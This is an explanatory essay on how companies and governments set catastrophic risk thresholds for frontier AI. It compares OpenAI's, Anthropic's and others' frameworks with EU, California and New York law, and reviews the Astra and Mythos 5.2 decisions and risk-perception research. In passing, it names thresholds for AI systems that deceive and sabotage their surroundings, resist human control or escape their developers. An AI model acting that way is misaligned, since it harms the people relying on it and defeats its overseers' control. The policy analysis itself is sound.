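# Whose perceptions of risk shape the catastrophic risk thresholds for AI

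## What catastrophic risk thresholds are and where judgment enters them

A catastrophic risk threshold for artificial intelligence is a limit past which a developer or government treats an AI system as too dangerous to build or release without further safeguards. These thresholds concern large-scale harms, such as a deliberately started pandemic, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or an AI system escaping human control. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds. Their policies have since served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research center GovAI.

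Setting a catastrophic risk threshold requires judgments about which harms count, how likely they are and how much risk to accept. Decades of research on nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards have found that these judgments vary with a person's values, employer and social position. The dispute over AI thresholds is therefore partly about whose judgment goes into them. Some people want to base the thresholds on expert estimates. Others reply that those estimates already reflect the experts' own values, that companies' interests determine the thresholds anyway, or that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable.

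### The kinds of threshold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples. By autumn 2026 the term covered systems such as OpenAI's Astra.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. One example is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic first issued it in 2023 and has revised it eight times. Frameworks rely heavily on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to respond in a stated way if a model reaches a stated capability.

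The limits come in several forms. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers safeguards or a halt once a model has it. One in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, but the 2025 text sets out every step of the reasoning. A training-compute threshold is an amount of calculation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training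 took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

Writers use "red line" more loosely, for a limit that a developer or government commits not to cross, or not to cross until some condition is met. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology is close to a red line in this sense. If a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel agent, the company commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. That condition matters in practice. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, presents Astra as the first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and describes stronger safeguards for its release.

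### From a harm to an accepted risk

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI help with a biological weapon, and a reader can follow such a threshold from beginning to end by reading both companies' documents.

A catastrophic risk threshold starts with a size of harm. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic sets a higher bar, using "catastrophic risk" to mean things like existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The stricter of its two biological thresholds is meant for events at least as bad as COVID-19. Evidence can help establish whether a given hazard could reach the chosen size, but the size itself is a value choice, and so is how to weigh different kinds of harm within it. OpenAI's wording counts a grave injury the same as a death and, taken literally,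 equates either with roughly a hundred million dollars of economic damage, though probably nobody intended it as an exchange rate.

The next step is a threat model, which describes a path from a model's capability to a specific harm. In OpenAI's, the model helps a novice with basic technical training, which leads to more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents. Most of what goes into a threat model is empirical, at least in principle: how many people would try, what stops them today, and how far advice from an AI system would get them. The data are thin, and Koessler and colleagues point out that they are also scattered, since developers know what the models can do while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. No company can model every path to disaster, so it has to choose which ones to write down, and that choice depends on values. A path that worries none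 of the people choosing is unlikely to get a test or a safeguard. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.

Developers then have to turn the threat model into a statement of what a model can do. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. How much a given amount of help raises the chance of an attack is an empirical question, but deciding how large a rise is "meaningful" is a value judgment. The baseline is also a choice. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that developers who compare each new model with the AI already on the market can come to accept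 an intolerable risk through a series of small increases. A baseline fixed at 2021 guards against this, although OpenAI may still allow some of these increases later, because its advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards suffice.

Choosing a test is the most technical step. Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use stand-ins. In September 2026, Anthropic reported testing its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with virology questions, long planning tasks, an exercise in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and sessions in which specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model. Whether performance on these tests predicts real-world danger is a hard empirical question. Values enter through how hard the testers try to draw out a model's abilities. OpenAI leans toward caution by testing versions of its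 models that almost never refuse and treating any one result as a lower bound on what an attacker could extract. By contrast, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raised the concern that one of Anthropic's tests for novel weapons was not demanding enough of the testers. The reviewers estimated that the human specialists who set the standard had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate what it can do.

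Someone then has to decide what result counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic's specialists rated the model's help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No formula turns these ratings into a yes or a no. OpenAI picks some indicative scores beforehand but leaves the decision to "holistic judgment". Anthropic conceded that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes its lower threshold, for known weapons, and treated Mythos 5.1 as having passed it. It concluded that the model fell short of the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion but objected that it relied on the subjective ratings of possibly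 fewer than ten experts.

Anthropic applied extra restrictions for the higher threshold anyway, as it had for the previous model. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites that earlier case as evidence that many decisions involve unclear cases below the official limit, and proposes keeping the limits as red lines and adding warning levels between them. The ratings are estimates of fact, but how to act when they conflict depends on which mistake the decision-maker would rather make.

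Safeguards also involve both factual estimates and value judgments. Anthropic relies on classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, along with controls on who may bypass them and security against theft of the model. A company can estimate how often these safeguards fail, but it can get the estimate wrong. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the filters had been missing from contractors' chats for eleven months. Deciding how strict to make a filter requires weighing safety against scientific research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from research on the toxic components of snake venom. Such research can look a lot like preparation for harm, so a filter that blocks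 dangerous work will sometimes block legitimate research too.

Some risk remains even with safeguards, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm; an advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic judged the remaining risk from known weapons to be "low, but still not negligible" and went ahead. Although the size of the remaining risk is an estimate, the decision to accept it is the clearest value judgment in the process, and neither "sufficiently" nor "low" is quantified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. It criticized the company, among other things, for not explicitly connecting its capability thresholds to its own definition of severe harm.

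### Putting a number behind the threshold

Koessler and colleagues would supply the missing number by having a company first state how much risk of a given harm is too much. They would prefer that a regulator do this, because they think it has more legitimacy. The company or regulator would then use a risk model to find the capability at which a system without safeguards would exceed that level, and set the capability threshold there. Everyday decisions would still depend mainly on capabilities. American nuclear regulators similarly use general safety goals to judge what new requirements to place on power plants.

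Committing to a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once the results are in, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A common unit, such as expected deaths, also makes different dangers comparable. Without one, a developer may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological threats and not notice.

The main reason not to forbid every release whose estimated risk is above the limit is that the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates rely on modeling and expert judgment, which work poorly for rare, enormous events and for dangers nobody has thought of. If a high estimate blocks a product, the company also has a reason to produce a low one, and the methods leave plenty of room to do it. Koessler and colleagues suggest some remedies, such as asking separate assessors to judge separate stages of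 an attack. For now, though, they think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. An estimate above the limit might oblige the company to run more tests or to notify its board or a regulator, perhaps with the power to veto the release.

A capability threshold derived from an unreliable risk model is unreliable too, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds, too, but not determine it. Later work has nonetheless built on the idea. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), for example, develops common risk thresholds for cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research because companies' own limits differ so much.

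Better estimates would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Other industries have far more data, yet the yearly probabilities they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of that spread reflects attitudes to large accidents. Dutch nuclear regulators accept a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be one in 10 million for 1,000 deaths. The regulators set it at one in a billion, a hundred times stricter, because they chose to be especially averse to large accidents.

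### A rule for release

The simplest version of the decision fits in a few lines of algebra. A developer must either release a model or withhold it, and the model is either dangerous or safe. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and B the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. The other two outcomes, releasing a safe model and withholding a dangerous one, count as costing nothing. The expected loss from release is then pL, and the expected loss from withholding is (1 − p)B. The developer should withhold when

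pL > (1 − p)B, that is, when p > B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. If L = 10B, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If L = 1,000B, it is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Take two people who have read the same evidence and both put p at 1%. One thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as losing the benefits. For her, release has an expected loss of 0.1B and withholding one of 0.99B, so she releases. The other thinks it would be a thousand times as bad. For him release costs 10B in expectation, against the same 0.99B, and he withholds. They agree completely about the model. (Philosophers of science discuss this dependence of "enough evidence" on the cost of error under the name of inductive risk.)

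People can also disagree about release because they disagree about the facts. Two people who both take L to be 10B will reach different decisions if one puts p at 1% and the other at 20%, and an observer who hears only "release" and "don't release" cannot tell which kind of disagreement it is. The threshold also depends on whose losses L includes. Suppose a catastrophe would cause society a loss of 1,000B, of which the developer would bear only a hundredth. If the developer counts all of B but only its own share of the loss, its threshold is 9%, while society's is 0.1%.

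In practice, a developer can also release a model to a few users or add safeguards that lower p or L, and withholding a model often only delays its benefits, which is a smaller loss than giving them up for good. The rule also assumes that deaths and benefits fit on one scale, and that a small chance of a huge loss is no worse than a certain loss of the same expected size, which the Dutch regulators evidently do not accept.

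The psychometric paradigm is one of two research traditions that try to explain why people judge risks differently. It uses surveys to explain how risky a hazard seems by its perceived qualities, chiefly how dreaded and how unfamiliar it is. On this account, a new and dreaded technology can seem riskier than a familiar one that kills more people every year.

Cultural cognition is the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's own group. Researchers usually measure those values as cultural worldviews, which are preferences about social order on two scales, from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism. If people form beliefs about AI risk this way, their values affect p as well as L and B, and it becomes much harder for them to agree on the facts before arguing about values.

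## The thresholds in force and who sets them

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments, hosts of the Seoul summit, secured written promises from sixteen AI companies, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable", take input from trusted parties such as its home government, and explain how it had chosen the thresholds. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below them. The commitments contain no figure for deaths, damage or probability, and nobody can enforce them.

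Companies still write the thresholds and decide when a model has crossed one. American state laws mostly require companies to publish their rules and follow them. The European Union goes further by letting its officials challenge a company's view of what risk is acceptable. None of the main government or company documents states the probability of catastrophe above which the risk is too high.

### The companies' frameworks

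OpenAI has two frameworks that define harm differently. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, counts harm as severe once thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or once economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three sources of such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's only stated reason for setting the bar for severe harm this high is that it directs attention to the worst risks, which doesn't explain why it chose thousands of people in particular.

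OpenAI wrote the framework, basing its criteria for choosing which dangers to track partly on Meta's framework. The company also takes feedback, "where appropriate", from academics, independent specialists, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government. A board committee oversees the leadership's decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but the framework gives nobody outside the company a veto.

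OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, exists to satisfy California law and the EU's code of practice. Its definition of harm includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage, and it adds two dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. (California also counts serious injuries. OpenAI mentions only fatalities, but it adopts the state's definition elsewhere in the document, so this is probably loose drafting.)

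The drop from thousands of deaths to about fifty does not bring in safeguards for biological weapons any earlier. The middle of the three tiers repeats the older framework's High threshold almost word for word, and the top tier repeats Critical, so a model would reach both frameworks' thresholds at the same time. The amount of harm seems to have little influence on where OpenAI sets its capability threshold.

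Anthropic does not use numbers to define harm. As of December 2, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July, as the latest. The policy has four thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to sabotage their surroundings, and the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and handles the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. It gives COVID-19 as its one benchmark without explaining why that is the right size.

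OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. The two measures are not quite the same, and neither company explains why it chose its multiple. Anthropic reworded its threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

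At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a report on the company's risks every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the board. The report needs approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

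Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic also writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety argument is adequate, since one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

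Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also addresses models that might resist human control. The framework doesn't specify a number of deaths. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

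Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes the test demanding, since a model would not meet it if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. xAI's framework of August 2025 gave a numerical threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. It also required the company's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That figure measures how often a model complies with a forbidden request, not the chance of a catastrophe, which would also depend on how many people ask and what they can do with the answers.

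### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which thirteen independent experts drafted in 2025 with input from more than a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four as in OpenAI's newer framework. It lets each signatory define acceptable risk in the first instance. The signatory sets its own risk tiers, explains why they are appropriate, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

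The European Commission can disagree. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate a model, demand safeguards, and restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it. In principle, a public authority therefore makes the final decision on acceptable risk, though it has no published number to apply. Meta declined to sign the code, but the act still binds the company, which has to show by other means that it complies.

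California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, drawing on a report by academics the governor had convened. The statute contains no explanation for either figure.

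Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a company that breaks its own framework, but the law gives no one the power to reject a threshold for being too lax.

New York's RAISE Act shows that a threshold can change without new evidence about AI. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments lowered the threshold to more than 50 people and removed the prohibition on release. The act takes effect in January 2027, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

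Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits give outsiders a regular role in checking the companies, but not the power to change the threshold.

A government can in practice overrule a developer without a threshold set out beforehand, as the strongest American intervention so far shows. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the US Commerce Department heard concerns about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model through informal talks. The department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted the restrictions but kept the right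 to reimpose them.

### The definitions compared

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | Kinds of harm | Tolerable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None; "sufficiently minimize" |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | None; "acceptable levels" |
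| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No figure; COVID-19 as benchmark for novel weapons | No figure | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | None; "strong argument" for safety |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, resistance to control | None |
| Meta, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | None |
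| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 killed | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure | None for harm; a limit on forbidden answers |
| Seoul commitments | No figure | No figure | "Severe risks" | None; "intolerable" |
| EU AI Act and code | No figure | No figure | Health, safety, security, rights, society; four named risks | None; the company defines "acceptable" |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, loss of control | None; "foreseeable and material" |
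| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | None; as in California |

An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but would fall far short of severe harm in OpenAI's older framework. An attack that killed 5,000 would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is unclear whether it would meet Anthropic's, because its main examples are existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. COVID-19, the benchmark for Anthropic's upper biological threshold, killed more than seven million people by the official count.

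The last column matters more to whose judgment counts. If a law required the yearly chance of such an event to stay below one in 100,000, an outsider could at least argue that a company's estimate was too low. The word "acceptable" sets no numerical limit to compare an estimate with. Under the newer framework, OpenAI does estimate the probability of harm for several of its risks, but it publishes no limit for those estimates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, likewise states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. It describes the expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected as "very unlikely". Two readers can accept both phrases and have probabilities in mind that differ by a factor of ten or more.

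The companies have only partly kept the promise they made in Seoul to explain their thresholds. They say a good deal about why a given capability is dangerous, but very little about why they set the limit at a particular number of deaths or speed of research.

### Astra and the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High.

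OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the evidence briefly. Internal tests "over the past few days" had shown large advances in cybersecurity and in coding over long tasks, and expert assessments supported this. The company had reached its conclusion the night before. It did not publish scores, name the experts or say which tests they had relied on. It also did not say who had made the decision. Under its framework, the leadership would do so on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

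OpenAI's failure to rule out that Astra could do these things was enough for the company to treat the model as over the threshold. It had described the same practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it said it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's response in August was milder. It paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also isolated its testing environments, extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. OpenAI may have reasoned that "cannot rule out" is different from "has reached", or that the new controls were the safeguards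 the framework called for, but it did not say which. By September it was presenting Astra as a Critical model.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

In November, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, called CB-2. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, and take a new weapon all the way from design to use.

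*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evidence from an exercise in which people worked with the model on one of two scenarios. The first concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the second rare earths, both presumably chosen as safer substitutes for weapons work. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the second, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days. They had estimated 8.4 working days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

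Those results suggest that the model saves experts a large and growing amount of time. Anthropic weighed them against the quality of the plans. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant, and it overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. These weaknesses were familiar. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had noted that the model still had several of the faults the company considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

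In this case the burden of proof lay on the claim that the model was dangerous. Because the threshold requires a model to replace an expert from start to finish, one persistent weakness keeps it below the threshold, however much it helps with everything else. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents at length, agreed with the result but objected that Anthropic had not said what higher score would have changed its answer. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

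In March 2025, Anthropic set its upper threshold at substantial help to the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The present test, about replacing scarce experts, dates from May 26, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, the company released Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed CB-2 either, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording, the model would probably have been much closer to crossing the threshold.

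A "yes" in November might have changed less than expected. At CB-2, Anthropic commits to extending its existing protections to more kinds of use and to sharing the most worrying paths to a weapon with policymakers. It only recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security against theft. The company had already expanded its biological safeguards on earlier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the new model. The public gets Fable, a version with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

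Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company will treat the model as dangerous if it asks whether it can rule out a crossing, but not if it asks whether it believes the model has crossed. Anthropic has asked both questions. Its 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, while its current policy requires the company to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed one.

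METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement that covered AI research but not biology, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. Anthropic's own answer was also less settled on research. On November 9 it said it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Mowshowitz thought Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the threshold by itself, citing a METR estimate that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic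 by a factor of about 1.9.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. In April the company had added to its policy that it may pause even when none of its commitments requires it.

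## The view that thresholds should rest on expert estimates

OpenAI relied partly on expert assessments when it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and Anthropic relied on graders' scores when it decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. Supporters of this approach argue that thresholds should rest on expert estimates because lay people fear vivid dangers more than deadly ones, governments that follow those fears waste effort, and only specialists can tell what a model's abilities make possible. If the estimates are poor, they would improve them.

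### The case for experts

Disasters cause only a minority of early deaths in industrialized countries. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) starts from a complaint by Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi that society's system for managing risks to life is deeply flawed. They argue that officials overreact to rare but conspicuous dangers, such as nuclear power and chemical releases, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. If $100 million could prevent either five deaths from a frightening chemical or fifty on the roads, spending it on the chemical would save 45 fewer people.

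Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, made the argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to pass strict laws, regulators fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the resulting rules add to the alarm. He wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, shielded from political pressure, to compare risks across agencies and direct effort to where it would save the most lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offered a psychological explanation he called probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people respond to how bad it would be (L in the release rule) and pay little attention to how likely it is (p).

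AI risks are also harder for most people to judge than familiar risks such as car crashes. Few people can say whether a chatbot's advice would get a novice past the step at which novices usually fail to grow a virus. People who can't judge that may go by how sinister a model sounds, and so want to ban a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports part of this case in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum points to aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum thinks risk estimates for AI are not yet reliable enough for that, so it regards capability thresholds as the best compromise for now. Both kinds of threshold depend largely on people who can measure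 what a model does.

But the Forum does not argue that experts alone should set the limits. It says that risk thresholds will require "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs" and calls for a multilateral discussion among stakeholders "from across the AI lifecycle". Elsewhere it gives developers, deployers and regulators as examples of actors in that lifecycle, and does not mention the public. This is still a large concession, because a specialist may know better than anyone how likely a model is to help a terrorist and have no special knowledge of how much of that risk other people should bear.

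### What people mean by risk

The research behind the general argument began in 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring the acceptable level of risk from accident records instead of asking people. He assumed that these records reveal lasting social preferences, and he compared deaths with estimated benefits for activities such as driving, flying and using electric power. According to *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), Starr found that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. People seemed to judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

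Starr's numbers did not hold up well when Otway and Cohen reanalyzed his data. The curves they fitted showed risk rising with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on three points, after they dropped a fourth to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two curves also crossed, which made any fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative. Starr's inputs were debatable too. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave at most about $100. Starr had hedged his results, and Otway and Cohen mostly blamed later readers for treating the results as laws. They still thought choice and personal control played an important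 part in which risks people accept.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. This is a problem for Starr's method, because a society may live with a risk for decades without having agreed to it.

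In 1979 Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared four groups in *Rating the Risks*: League members, students, members of the Active Club, a business and professional club, and 15 people who worked in risk assessment. Each person ordered the 30 items by risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times that risk. The League members and the students put nuclear power first. The experts judged it much less risky than those two groups did, and judged surgery, swimming and X-rays more risky. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth and considered pesticides far safer than the other lay groups did.

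The researchers then compared the risk scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, available for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores correlated so closely with the estimates that the researchers concluded the experts took "risk" to mean yearly deaths, while lay scores correlated only moderately. The claim that public fear does not match actual harm rests mainly on this finding.

Lay people also seemed to get some of the facts wrong. The researchers asked them how many people each hazard would kill in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year. The Reactor Safety Study, the leading official assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people, about a thirtieth as many, and put the odds against it happening in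 the following year at about two million to one. That death toll excluded later deaths from cancer.

### How researchers built the map of dread

To find out what besides the number of deaths explained lay people's scores, Slovic and his colleagues had participants rate every hazard on nine scales, including how voluntary it was, how well people understood it, how much control they had over it, how much they dreaded it and how likely a mishap was to be fatal. Many of the scales overlapped. For example, risks that people chose usually also seemed familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to reduce the nine scales to fewer dimensions.

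The calculation starts with a table of each hazard's average rating on each scale. The analyst rescales the columns so that every scale has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If z₁ to z₉ are a hazard's nine rescaled ratings, its score on a factor is a weighted sum:

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉.

The method finds the weights (whose squares must add up to 1) that spread the hazards' scores as widely as possible. It then finds a second set of weights that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and gives scores uncorrelated with the first scores. The analyst then rotates the two axes until each scale contributes mainly to one of them, which makes the axes easier to interpret. A hazard's two scores are its coordinates on the map.

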